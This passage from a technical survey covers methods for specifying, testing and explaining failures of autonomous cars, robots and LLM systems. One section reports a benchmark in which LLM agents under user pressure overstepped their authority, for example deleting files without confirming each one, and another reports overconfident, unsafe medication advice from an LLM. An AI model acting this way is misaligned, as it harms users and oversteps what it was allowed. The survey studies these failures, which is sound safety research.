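The speed rule shows why a regulator needs more than the average margin. Before retraining, the average was −0.13, which is "marginal" on ROVER's scale for the game. Yet 70% of the runs broke the limit, and their average margin was −11.45, meaning a peak of about 101 km/h. Runs far below the limit offset them in the average. For the track rule, every failing run scored exactly −19, before and after retraining, so the severity score cannot distinguish a car that returned slightly late from one that never returned. This is probably because the type of surface under the car is a category, not a measured distance.

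The improvement also may not be due to the regulator's feedback alone, because the robot's software was under-trained and then received a few hundred more training episodes. The team did not retrain a comparison system without the feedback. On a real TurtleBot3, the retrained software took a smoother path than the original, though it turned more often than in simulation.

Sakano and colleagues state that ROVER does not address coverage or rare events. It scores only the behaviour in the sampled runs, and 100 runs can easily miss a rare failure. Another limitation they list is that human regulators can translate rules ambiguously, and they hope that language models will help to standardise the translation.

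### Whether people can read formal rules

Sakano and colleagues want regulators to share their STL rules with developers to promote "shared interpretability". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that temporal logic made a system interpretable. Three cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Many researchers have assumed that formal rules are readable because each symbol has an exact meaning and anyone who knows the symbols can put a rule into words.

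They then ran such a test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a small grid and a rule limiting how the blue team could move. They judged whether blue would win with every plan that obeyed the rule. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plans lose, or no because no plan can obey the rule. Each participant judged 30 cases, with the rule shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

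Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, where guessing would give about 33%. They leaned towards approving rules, so they were usually right when a rule guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants tended to prefer the text.

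For a regulator, the tendency to approve is the most worrying result, because a reader who makes this mistake approves a rule that lets a dangerous car through. The experiment can't show how often real regulators would make it, because it used a toy game with no serious consequences and participants who were new to the task. It also can't show that the three formats work equally well, since a study of this size could miss a modest difference. On the other hand, MIT News (2023) quotes Siu as saying that the rules were at most a paragraph long, much shorter than those of any real system.

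*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether working through examples would help, using a similar grid game with 55 people. A control group only judged the rules. Two other groups also had to draw runs that obeyed the rule, either three winning runs before they could approve it or one losing run before they could reject it. For one of these groups, software checked that the runs obeyed the rule.

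Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew runs without checking 66%, and the group with checking 67%. These differences were not significant, and the drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task. The 65% is not clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants now had only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%. The analysis also left out eight people who had given up.

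With about 15 people per group and a single session, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from drawing, and it provides little evidence about the effect of months of practice. Drawing plausibly didn't help because it is easy to draw three winning runs under most flawed rules, and those drawings don't show whether the rule also allows losing runs. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rule would stop it.

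### Common misreadings

People sometimes misunderstand what a rule means, even though that is easier than judging whether it excludes every bad outcome. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of surveys of students and researchers on linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL that deals with on/off conditions and steps instead of measured quantities and seconds. Participants got 15–24% of answers wrong when translating formulas into English and 28–47% wrong when translating English into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, tested people from a research symposium on the subject, many of them experts. They got 8% of answers wrong when deciding whether a given run satisfied a formula, 20% when describing formulas and 34% when writing them.

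Writers often leave out an "always" that they take for granted. Someone who wants the car to stop within five seconds and stay stopped might write $F_{[0,5]}(v \le 0.1)$. A car that halts for an instant and then drives on satisfies that formula.

Readers misread "until" in several ways. Take the rule "the car stays stopped until the crosswalk is clear". Some readers think the car must move off once the crosswalk is clear, but the formal "until" lets it stay stopped. Others miss that "until" also requires the crosswalk to become clear at some point. If a pedestrian stands in the crosswalk for the whole run, the run breaks the rule, even though the car correctly stayed stopped.

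### Choosing how to present the rule

The company could present its revised crosswalk rule in four forms:

- **Formula:** $G_{[0,3]}(d < 2 \rightarrow v \le 0.1)$.
- **Plain text:** "At every moment, if the pedestrian is less than 2 m from the car, the car is stationary or nearly so."
- **Decision tree:** Is the pedestrian less than 2 m away? If not, the rule holds. If so, is the car going at 0.1 m/s or less? If it is, the rule holds, and otherwise the car has broken it.
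- **Worked runs:** A stopped car, with a pedestrian brushing past its bumper, satisfies the rule. A car creeping forward at 0.3 m/s with the pedestrian 1.5 m away breaks it. A car passing 2.1 m from the pedestrian at 42 km/h satisfies it.

Most people who read the last run will rightly object to it. The company needs another rule that limits the car's speed near pedestrians. The other three forms also permit that run, but readers have to think of it on their own.

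The formula should be the version that counts in a dispute, because the testing software needs it. Text is better for officials and residents, mainly because they are more likely to read it than a formula. A tree is useful when a rule has several branches, but it adds little here. No form has yet performed well in an experiment on judging whole STL rules. Neither MIT study tested worked runs prepared in advance.

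Some evidence for worked runs comes from a related task, choosing the right formula among several candidates. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree and asks the user to rate them. This worked significantly better than showing users the candidate formulas, and it helped catch situations where every candidate was wrong. In *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic typically rated 8 to 13 runs before reaching a result.

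Example runs also help the people who write rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates a standard for driving scenarios into STL. The researchers used a tool that generates example signals for a formula, and the examples revealed places where the formulas didn't match what they meant, even though they had backgrounds in logic.

A set of only obviously safe and obviously fatal crossings would reveal little about whether readers understand the rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software generate varied runs that only just satisfy it. For the crosswalk, those would include the car that passes at 2.1 m.

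### Testing the rule before relying on it

Automated checks can catch some errors before any readers are involved. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one language model translates a formal rule back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement guarantee the same thing. Letting the judge see the formal rule as well lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The tests covered program specifications and mathematical theorems, so the method's accuracy on STL is unknown. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), software recovers a rule from a user's verdicts on individual runs. After ten initial runs, it needed about six more on average, but the user was simulated and never misjudged a run.

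Automated checks are worth running even after people have reviewed the rules. In an evaluation described in *Intent Formalization* (2026), automated checks exposed five faulty specifications that human labelling had missed. The paper also notes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what they intended.

The test on readers should use people like those who will rely on the rule. For the city's permit, that means officials and a few residents, not the company's engineers. Each person gets the rule as the company plans to publish it, then watches a dozen short animated runs and marks whether each one satisfies or breaks the rule.

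The testers should pick runs on which a likely misreading gives the wrong verdict. Prasad and colleagues produce such misreadings systematically by rewriting a correct formula to match a known misconception. For example, a reader might think the car only has to stop at some moment while the pedestrian is near. That reader would wrongly approve a run in which the car stops for a second and then rolls past the pedestrian. About half the runs should break the rule, or readers who approve everything will score well. A pass mark of ten out of twelve is reasonable, since someone who guesses would reach it only 2% of the time.

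Readers then need a harder task, because the MIT participants' main weakness was approving rules that permitted a loss. The testers can show readers several versions of the rule, some with planted flaws, and ask whether a car trying to hurt the pedestrian could obey each version and still succeed. Siu and colleagues suggest having people choose the valid rule from a set, which may reduce their tendency to approve. The testers should report how often readers approved a flawed version separately from overall accuracy, and they should not treat readers' confidence as evidence of understanding.

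A larger panel is more likely to reveal a misreading. If one person in five misreads the rule, a panel of ten has about an 11% chance of including nobody who misreads it, and a panel of twenty has about a 1% chance. When readers fail the test, the company should change the rule or its wording and repeat the test with new people, since the first panel will have learned the answers.

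## Find failures and describe when they happen

Once the crosswalk company has a safety rule that its readers understand, it can search for simulated crossings that break the rule. The search might find a run of ninety disturbance values that ends with the car hitting the pedestrian. An engineer can replay the collision but can't tell from the replay which of the ninety values mattered. In this run, the pedestrian sped up slightly after 0.4 seconds and a sensor misplaced them by 15 cm after 1.2 seconds, but the car might have hit them even without these two disturbances.

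The run may also be too improbable to be worth fixing. As a baseline for their own method, Corso and Kochenderfer used importance sampling, which finds rare failures by drawing unusual disturbances more often than the disturbance model would. They doubled the spread of every disturbance in the crosswalk case, and 13% of runs then ended in a collision. But the average likelihood of those runs under the original disturbance model was about 5 × 10⁻³², against 9 × 10⁻³ for the collision with a pedestrian who keeps walking. (The paper heads this column "log-likelihood", but the numbers make sense only as likelihoods.)

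A failure description is a short statement of the conditions under which the system fails. It is more useful than a single failing run because, with a good description, the engineer knows what to change and can generate more failing runs to test the repair.

### Evolving a description

Corso and Kochenderfer search over STL formulas instead of single runs. Their formulas describe disturbances, such as "the pedestrian's acceleration stays below 0.1 m/s²", and the search looks for a formula whose matching runs end in a collision and are as likely as possible. It works as follows:

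1. Generate 1,000 random formulas. A grammar, which lists the permitted building blocks and how they fit together, ensures that each one is valid STL.
2. For each formula, draw several runs that match it. Drawing runs freely and discarding the mismatches would take too long when a formula is demanding, so the method turns the formula into limits on individual values and draws within them. It restricts as little as it can. For "the pedestrian at some point accelerates above 1 m/s²", it picks one moment at random, forces the acceleration above 1 there, and leaves every other value to the disturbance model.
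3. Simulate the runs and score the formula. A safe run scores zero and a colliding run scores its likelihood, so with $N$ runs the score of formula $\varphi$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i \text{ ends in a collision}\}.$$

4. Build a new set of formulas from the old one, by keeping good formulas (with probability 0.3), by combining parts of two formulas (0.3), or by replacing part of a formula with something random (0.4).
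5. Repeat for 30 rounds and return the best formula.

The score is higher for formulas whose runs are likely and end in a collision. It does not increase when a formula covers many different collisions, so a formula that describes only one likely collision can score higher than one that describes a family of them.

### What the formulas describe

In the left-turn test, the car turns across the path of an oncoming car. Every 0.18 seconds, the oncoming driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976. Otherwise the driver speeds up or slows down moderately (0.01 each), speeds up or slows down hard (0.001 each), toggles the turn signal (0.001), or changes their mind about turning (0.001). The method produced one formula for each of three starting situations. A formula's hit rate is the share of runs matching it in which the system fails.

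| Starting situation | Formula | Meaning | Hit rate | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car 29 m away at 10 m/s; the car should turn first | $G_{[0,0.36]}\,a_{\text{maj}}$ | The oncoming car speeds up hard in the first two steps | 0.968 | 0.008 |
| Oncoming car 29 m away at 20 m/s; the car should wait | $G_{[0,0]}\,B$ | The oncoming car toggles its turn signal at the start but drives straight on | 0.994 | Printed as 9.20 |
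| Oncoming car 43 m away at 29 m/s; the car should wait | $G_{[0,0.36]}\,B \lor d_{\text{maj}}$ | The oncoming car toggles its signal or brakes hard in the first two steps | 0.164 | 0.0018 |

The value 9.20 can't be right, because no share of runs can exceed 1. An exponent is probably missing from the table. Either 0.0092 or 0.092 would fit the paper's statement that the formulas produced at least ten times as many failures as the baseline.

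The turn-signal formula is the most useful to an engineer. The car's software uses turn signals and right-of-way rules to predict what oncoming traffic will do, so a misleading signal sends the car into the other car's path. A repair could make the software rely on an oncoming car's signal only after that car slows down. The formula with a hit rate of 0.164 is much looser, since about five in six runs that match it end safely. The example collision that Corso and Kochenderfer show for this formula resembles the turn-signal collision, so the hard-braking alternative may mostly add harmless runs.

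A high hit rate doesn't mean that the condition is common. For the formulas in the table's first two rows, the paper reports similar likelihoods, 0.78 and 0.82, but these are averages over the steps of a run, and most steps are ordinary. Under the disturbance model, two hard accelerations in a row have a probability of one in a million, while a single signal toggle has a probability of one in a thousand. The misleading signal therefore deserves attention first. (Turning a description into a full failure probability takes more work, which a later section covers.)

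The comparison with importance sampling also leaves out the simulated runs needed for the search. The method scores up to 30,000 formulas, 1,000 in each of 30 rounds, and each formula needs at least one run. At a failure rate of 0.008, importance sampling would find about 240 collisions in 30,000 runs. The real advantage of the evolved formula is that, unlike importance sampling, it gives engineers a one-sentence description of when collisions happen.

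The car in these tests was a rule-based driver model, and someone who read its code could have guessed that a false turn signal would fool it. The tests are therefore a reasonable check that the method finds real weaknesses, but they are weak evidence about cars driven by neural networks, whose failures may not follow such simple conditions. Each formula also describes failures from a single starting situation, so the hit rate could be quite different if the oncoming car started 35 m away instead of 29 m.

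The crosswalk formulas look even better, with a hit rate of 1.0 under both disturbance models, against 0.13 and 0.08 for importance sampling. But they fix exact values. With fairly accurate sensors, the formula is

$$G(a_x = 0.019 \land a_y = -0.026),$$

where $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, in m/s². No real pedestrian holds an acceleration to the nearest thousandth for three seconds, and a model with continuous values gives an exact match a probability of zero. The hit rate of 1.0 therefore applies to one particular way of walking. The score probably encouraged this, because a single very likely path scores higher than a range of paths around it.

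The company can find out how far the danger extends by widening the formula. It could allow accelerations within 0.05 m/s² of the original values, then 0.1, then 0.2, and measure the hit rate each time. If the hit rate stays near 1.0 up to 0.2 and then drops, "the pedestrian keeps a roughly steady pace" is a fair description. If it drops at 0.05, the method has found a rare collision that depends on accelerations very close to the original values.

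### Hit rate and coverage

A description's coverage is the share of all failures it accounts for. Suppose the company simulates 1,000 crossings and 40 end in a collision. Its analysts propose two descriptions. Rule A is "the pedestrian keeps a steady pace throughout". Rule B is "the pedestrian never slows down", which also includes people who speed up.

| | Matching runs | Collisions among them | Hit rate | Coverage | Collision rate in all other runs |
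|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 13 of 970 (1.3%) |
| Rule B | 60 | 38 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 2 of 940 (0.2%) |

If the company reports only rule A, readers learn that the car hits steady walkers nine times out of ten, but not that 13 of the 40 collisions happened some other way. Every run that matches A also matches B, so subtracting A's counts from B's shows that 11 of those 13 collisions happened in the 30 runs where the pedestrian sped up. The company could adjust the car for steady walkers, rerun the 30 crossings that match A without a collision, and announce that it had fixed the problem, even though the car might still hit more than a third of the people who speed up halfway across.

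Rule B has a drawback too, because 22 of its 60 matching runs were safe, compared with 3 of 30 for rule A. If the car responds to a match by slowing down a little, those false alarms hardly matter and rule B is the better trigger. If it responds with an emergency stop, which could cause a rear-end crash, rule A might be better. A city official deciding whether to issue a permit doesn't have that reason to prefer rule A, and should see both rules.

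Coverage and hit rate are each easy to maximise alone. The description "any crossing" has a coverage of 1.0 and a hit rate of 0.04, which is the overall collision rate. A description that copies one colliding run exactly has a hit rate of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.025. The evolved crosswalk formulas are close to the second extreme.

Small counts make both numbers uncertain. If 27 of 30 matching runs fail, the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.97. The estimate will also be too high if the analysts tried hundreds of rules and kept the one that looked best, so they should measure the chosen rule again on new runs.

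Coverage also depends on how the testers found the failures. If a search keeps finding the same kind of collision, a description of that kind will seem to cover nearly all failures. Corso and Kochenderfer's method can't measure coverage by itself, because it simulates only runs that match the formula under test. They list better coverage of the disturbance space as future work. A tester could collect failures separately, for instance by importance sampling, and count how many the formula matches.

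### Trees and clusters

Testers who already have many runs, both failing and safe, can sort them with a decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) builds trees whose questions are short temporal-logic formulas. A search picks the question that best separates failing runs from safe ones, with a penalty for long questions, then repeats the process on each group. Runs that end up in the same final group form a category, described by the answers that led there.

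They applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are on course to collide. The data covered 10,000 simulated encounters, of which 863 ended in a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each encounter consisted of 77 quantities recorded every second for 50 seconds. One of the trees sorted the encounters into 16 categories, six of them for near-collisions.

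The categories helped separate failures worth fixing from those that no system could prevent. In one category, which contained only two encounters, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. In the example that Lee and colleagues show, this happened five seconds before the near-collision, too late for any instruction to help because the simulated pilots took five seconds to respond. In another category, the two aircraft received their first instructions at different times and crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting, so following the instructions brought them closer together. A developer could work on this problem, although Lee and colleagues expect it to be rare in real flights. The results informed the development of ACAS X.

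The best version of the tree had a precision (hit rate) of 0.855 and a recall (coverage) of 0.905. These figures average the near-collisions with the safe encounters, which are much easier to classify. Together with the overall accuracy of 95.9%, they imply a hit rate of roughly 0.72 and a coverage of roughly 0.84 for near-collisions alone. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a tree that labelled every encounter safe would reach 91%.

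Unlike the evolved formulas, a tree puts each failure in exactly one category, so the category counts add up to the total. But it ignores how probable each run is. Its descriptions can also become long, since each question averaged about five symbols and a category may need four questions. Lee and colleagues suggest translating the formulas piece by piece into phrases such as "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding". The company should test these translations on readers, as it would the safety rule.

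Clustering groups similar runs without labels, which is useful when testers don't yet know what kinds of failure exist. The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. In *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* (2016), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues compared seven simulated lane changes using a standard measure of shape. The measure grouped a car that swung far past its new lane with one that barely did, because the two behaved alike before the lane change.

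Their alternative starts from a template with blanks, such as "after a lane change, the car overshoots by more than $a$ metres within $\tau$ seconds". For each run, software finds the values of $a$ and $\tau$ at which the run only just satisfies the template, then groups runs with similar values. The lane changes fell into three groups, corresponding to a good controller, one that needed tuning and one that failed to follow the lane at all. An STL formula describes each group.

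The method can find only the differences that the template allows for. With a template about overshoot, it would miss a car that changed lanes without overshooting but cut off a cyclist. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by learning formulas automatically. Earlier methods needed either a template from the user or a restricted form of STL. Someone still has to choose which signals to record, and a formula can't describe a cyclist who isn't in the simulation.

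### Categories coded by people

These methods need numbers that software can compare with a threshold, but someone usually has to read a language model's bad medical advice to see what is wrong with it. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England and asked it to find medication problems and propose solutions. An experienced clinician then checked every answer.

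The answers couldn't be judged simply by comparing them with what doctors had done, because in the records medication changed within three months almost as often when a review had found no problem (30.2% of cases) as when it had found one (30.8%).

The clinician judged that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem, and the model flagged all of them. It also correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71, so it agreed with the clinician on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of patients. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully correct solution in 71 of those 121. Overall, it gave a completely correct answer for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

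Normand and colleagues then sorted 178 failures in 148 patients by the reason for each:

- Overconfidence (51 failures). The model acted when it should have gathered more information, for example by advising that a patient stop a specialist's drug without asking the specialist.
- Guidelines applied without regard to the patient (49). It recommended restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier.
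- Misunderstanding of how care works in practice (30). One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping one. Its instructions had warned that such prescriptions are common.
- Factual errors (25). In three different cases, it misidentified a brand of heart medicine in three different ways.
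- Unsafe routes to a sensible goal (23). It advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing the dose gradually.

This breakdown is far more useful to a developer than the 46.9%. For example, giving the model a drug database might prevent many of the factual errors, but those make up only 14% of the failures. A clinician also rated how much harm each failure would likely have caused if someone had followed the advice without checking it. About 92% would have caused no harm or mild harm, and one could have caused severe harm.

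The categories cover every failure that the team coded, but the study gives no hit rate for them. The hit rate for split doses would be the share of all patients with intentional split doses whom the model mishandled. A clinic needs that number to decide whether to send such patients to a pharmacist instead. The study does report that the average score fell as the number of medicines rose, from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. However, age, number of medicines and number of long-term conditions together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so complexity is a poor guide to which patients the model will mishandle.

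The failure list also depends on one clinician, who saw the model's answers while judging the cases and may have been swayed by them. Normand and colleagues tested for this by running the model ten times on each patient. Given how much its answers varied, it should have agreed with a fixed judgement about 87.8% of the time. The clinician agreed with it 7.9 percentage points more often than that, which the researchers treat as a sign of bias towards the model. When the model initially found nothing wrong with a patient, it found nothing wrong on a later run only 62.9% of the time, so a second run on the same 277 patients would have produced a somewhat different set of failures.

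### Failure profiles for agents

A language-model agent can fail at any point in a series of actions, so a useful description of a failure has to cover the actions as well as the result. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools. In each scenario, another model played a user who spent up to four turns pressing the agent to do something unsafe. GPT-5.4 then labelled the whole episode safe or unsafe.

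They examined 170 unsafe episodes in detail. For each one they recorded what triggered the failure, the earliest unsafe decision or action, the limit that the agent overstepped, and what it should have done instead. Four main causes accounted for 143 of the 170:

| Main cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about what the agent had authority to do | 48 |
| Giving in to pressure from the user | 40 |
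| Misreading the context | 29 |
| Too little thought about consequences | 26 |

In 93 episodes, the first unsafe step came by the second turn. Jia and colleagues pair the profiles with possible safeguards, such as requiring a confirmation that names the exact files before an agent can delete anything.

These counts come from an uneven sample, in which Llama-3.3-70B supplied 50 of the 170 episodes and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 only two. Llama and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, account for 27 of the 48 failures of authority, so newer agents may fail in a different pattern.

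The profiles also partly repeat the labels the test designers started with. All 19 failures in scenarios about misread intentions have "context misinterpretation" as their main cause, and all 13 in scenarios about drifting goals have "objective drift". This confirms that the scenarios tested what the designers intended but adds little to what they already knew.

Like the medical categories, the profiles describe only failures. The full test results also include the safe episodes, so they provide the missing hit rates. In scenarios with misleading context, GPT-5.4 judged 77.9% of episodes unsafe, compared with an average of 47.1% across all scenarios. These rates come from tests that deliberately put agents under pressure, and would probably be lower with ordinary users.

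Test length also affects which failures appear. When Jia and colleagues reran 180 scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. For failures that build up over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. A profile built from four-turn episodes therefore understates how often these failures happen.

People can disagree about whether an agent's behavior was unsafe, though they rarely disagree about whether a collision happened. In one episode, a user asks for a list of old files that might be worth deleting, then tells the agent to delete the largest batch without confirming each item. The agent does so, and the judge model labels this unsafe because the user never confirmed the exact files. Some people would say the user had given permission. Pairs of human annotators labelled 160 episodes and agreed on 80% of them. Where they agreed,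 GPT-5.4 gave the same label 85% of the time. A hit rate of 0.90 for one of these failure descriptions could easily be 0.80 with a different judge.

### Validity, exposure and violations

A count of failures can also mislead when some of the tests never put the system in danger. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into simulated robot arms, such as a delayed movement or an instruction with two objects swapped. For each test, it separately checks three things that most reports merge: whether the fault occurred, whether the robot then encountered the dangerous condition, and whether it broke a safety rule.

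In the main comparison, EAST made 600 attempts. Of these, 515 produced a valid test, 392 exposed the robot to the danger, and 182 ended in a violation. The violation rate is therefore 30% of attempts, 35% of valid tests or 46% of exposures, and readers need to know which rate a report uses.

Which fault looks worst can depend on whether violations are counted over all tests or only over tests that exposed the robot to danger. In a separate experiment, each type of fault had 200 valid tests. Overriding the gripper's commands led to 76 violations and deleting the target from the instruction led to 67, so the rates over all tests were about the same. But the gripper fault exposed the robot to danger in only 103 tests, compared with 166 for the instruction fault. Once exposed, the robot broke a safety rule 74% of the time with the gripper fault and 40% of the time with the instruction fault.

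Whether a test exposed the system to a safety challenge matters most when the test finds no failure. Tian and colleagues also ran 600 tests with the simulator's standard randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions without injecting a fault. All 600 were valid and none led to a violation. By EAST's definition, none had exposed the robot to a safety challenge, yet a developer could present the result as an excellent safety record.

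They also record whether the robot completed its task, separately from safety. The robot completed its task in 82 of the 182 violations. In one of these, it was told to put a plate on a container instead of the container on the plate. It released the container in the wrong place, which counted as a violation, but later finished the original task. Someone who checked only the final position would have recorded a success.

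The type of fault was a poor description of when the robots failed. Five quite different faults, including a shifted object, changed friction and a delayed arm, each led to 67 or 68 violations in 200 tests. The tests without an effective fault produced no violations, so the faults do seem to matter. But the near-identical counts suggest that the task or the robot's controller largely determined which runs failed, and a better description would include both.

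Tian and colleagues group violations by their observable pattern, so a hundred repetitions of the same mistake count as one kind of failure. A simple strategy that always used the first applicable fault had the highest violation rate, 41% of its valid tests, but found the fewest kinds of failure, only 8. Random selection among sensible faults had a rate of 36% and found 39 kinds. EAST found 27, even though it tried all 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault, while random selection tried at most 63 in any one repetition. Tian and colleagues also use "coverage" to mean how many of these combinations a method tried, which does not directly measure the share of failures that a description accounts for.

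## Trace failures to components and causes

The conditions in a failure description can accompany failures without causing them. Suppose the crosswalk car's sensors had misplaced the pedestrian by more than 10 cm in 30 of the company's 40 simulated collisions, but in only a fifth of its safe crossings. The sensor error might have caused the collisions. It's also possible that the sensors track fast walkers badly, and that fast walkers reach the lane sooner, which leaves the car less time to stop. In that case, walking speed causes the collisions, and better sensors wouldn't prevent any.

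An engineer can tell the two apart with an intervention, which means changing one factor, holding the rest fixed and rerunning the test. In a simulator, the engineer can replay all ninety disturbance values of a run and change only the chosen factor, whereas nobody can repeat the same crossing on a real street with a better sensor.

### Change one part at a time

Suppose the car has three parts. Perception locates the pedestrian, prediction estimates where they will go, and braking slows the car. In one colliding run, perception misplaces the pedestrian by 15 cm. Prediction takes 1.4 seconds to conclude that the pedestrian will keep walking, and the car then brakes at its comfortable 2 m/s². It reaches the crosswalk at 7.9 m/s (28 km/h) and hits the pedestrian, who is about a metre past the centre of the lane. The engineer replays the run with one change at a time:

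| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Perception receives the pedestrian's true position | The same collision at 7.9 m/s |
| Prediction expects the pedestrian to keep walking from the start | The car stops 0.8 m before the crosswalk |
| The car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 2 | The car stops 1.5 m before the crosswalk |

The sensor error made no difference to this collision. Changing either the prediction or the braking would have prevented it, so there is no single cause to repair and the company has to choose. Harder braking still works when prediction is slow, but it raises the risk of a rear-end crash. With both changes, the car would stop about 18 m before the crosswalk.

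One run can't show which change helps most. The company should repeat the exercise on all 40 collisions and count how many each change prevents. It should also rerun the safe crossings, because a change that prevents some collisions can cause others.

When an engineer reruns a failure with one part of the car changed, it isn't always obvious what to hold constant. A real pedestrian may speed up or step back when the car slows. If the engineer holds the pedestrian's path constant, the rerun measures only the effect of the changed part. If the engineer holds constant the rule for how the pedestrian reacts, the rerun is closer to what would happen on the street. The results can differ, so the company has to state which one it reports.

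### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Three parts allow only eight combinations of changes, but a scene with 19 obstacles allows more than 500,000, so engineers need a way to search them. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track.

For each crash they build a causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for how the variables affect one another. Theirs has one on/off variable for each obstacle (present or removed) and one outcome. Let $V$ be all the obstacles in the scene, and let $O(A) = 1$ if a run with only the obstacles in $A$ ends in the original crash, into the same obstacle. They define two kinds of explanation:

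- A sufficient explanation is a set $S$ that reproduces the crash by itself, so $O(S) = 1$.
- A necessary explanation is a set $S$ whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome, so $O(V \setminus S) = 0$.

Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside $S$ would do the same.

In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 changes the outcome, although those two obstacles alone would not cause the crash.

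Testers can reproduce a rare failure by keeping a sufficient explanation fixed and varying everything else, but to avoid the failure they need a necessary explanation. The same definitions apply to the crosswalk run that ended in a collision if each component's shortcoming is treated as a switch that can be on or off. Slow prediction and gentle braking together form the only sufficient explanation, and each alone is a necessary one. The sensor error is not part of either kind of explanation.

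Yaacov and colleagues search for a necessary explanation as follows:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, rerun the simulation each time, and record which removals change the outcome. They used 50 such samples.
2. Discard any successful group that contains a smaller successful group. Give each obstacle a responsibility score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it, or 0 if none does.
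3. Starting with the highest score, remove obstacles one after another until the outcome changes.
4. Look for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also changes the outcome.

The experiments used two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, and 15 kinds of track with 15 to 19 obstacles each. The search could not remove the obstacle the car had hit, since that would have been a trivial answer. In all 75 settings, the method needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search, with savings from 5% to 78%. In some MetaDrive settings, the scores saved barely more runs than it took to estimate them.

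The explanations also help find a nearby scene in which the car avoids the original crash. The method moves only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. With 400 simulation runs, it always succeeded in LiteRacer, as did random changes. In MetaDrive it didn't always succeed, but it did so more often than random changes or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. Its scenes were also closer to the original than those from both other methods in 74 of the 75 settings, which makes it easier for an engineer to see what mattered.

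A changed outcome can still be unsafe. Under the formal definition, the outcome also changes if the car misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 9. A company using this method for repairs would therefore have to check separately that the car reached the end of the track.

The causal model also assumes that the obstacles don't move, that each can be removed without affecting the others, and that nothing else in the run varies by chance. It includes only obstacles as possible causes, so the method can't identify the controller as a cause, even though a better driver might have avoided all of them. The method builds on *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which covered only sufficient explanations. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends the approach to inputs that can take any value in a range. That would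 suit the crosswalk better, since walking speed can't be removed the way an obstacle can.

### Search recorded runs for the bad decision

Sometimes engineers have a large log of past runs and want to know which decision led to a failure. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, start from a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a decision caused a failure in a particular run if:

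- the decision and the failure both happened;
- a different decision would have avoided the failure, possibly with some other variables set to particular values;
- the original decision still leads to the failure when those other variables take these values;
- no smaller part of the decision meets the other conditions.

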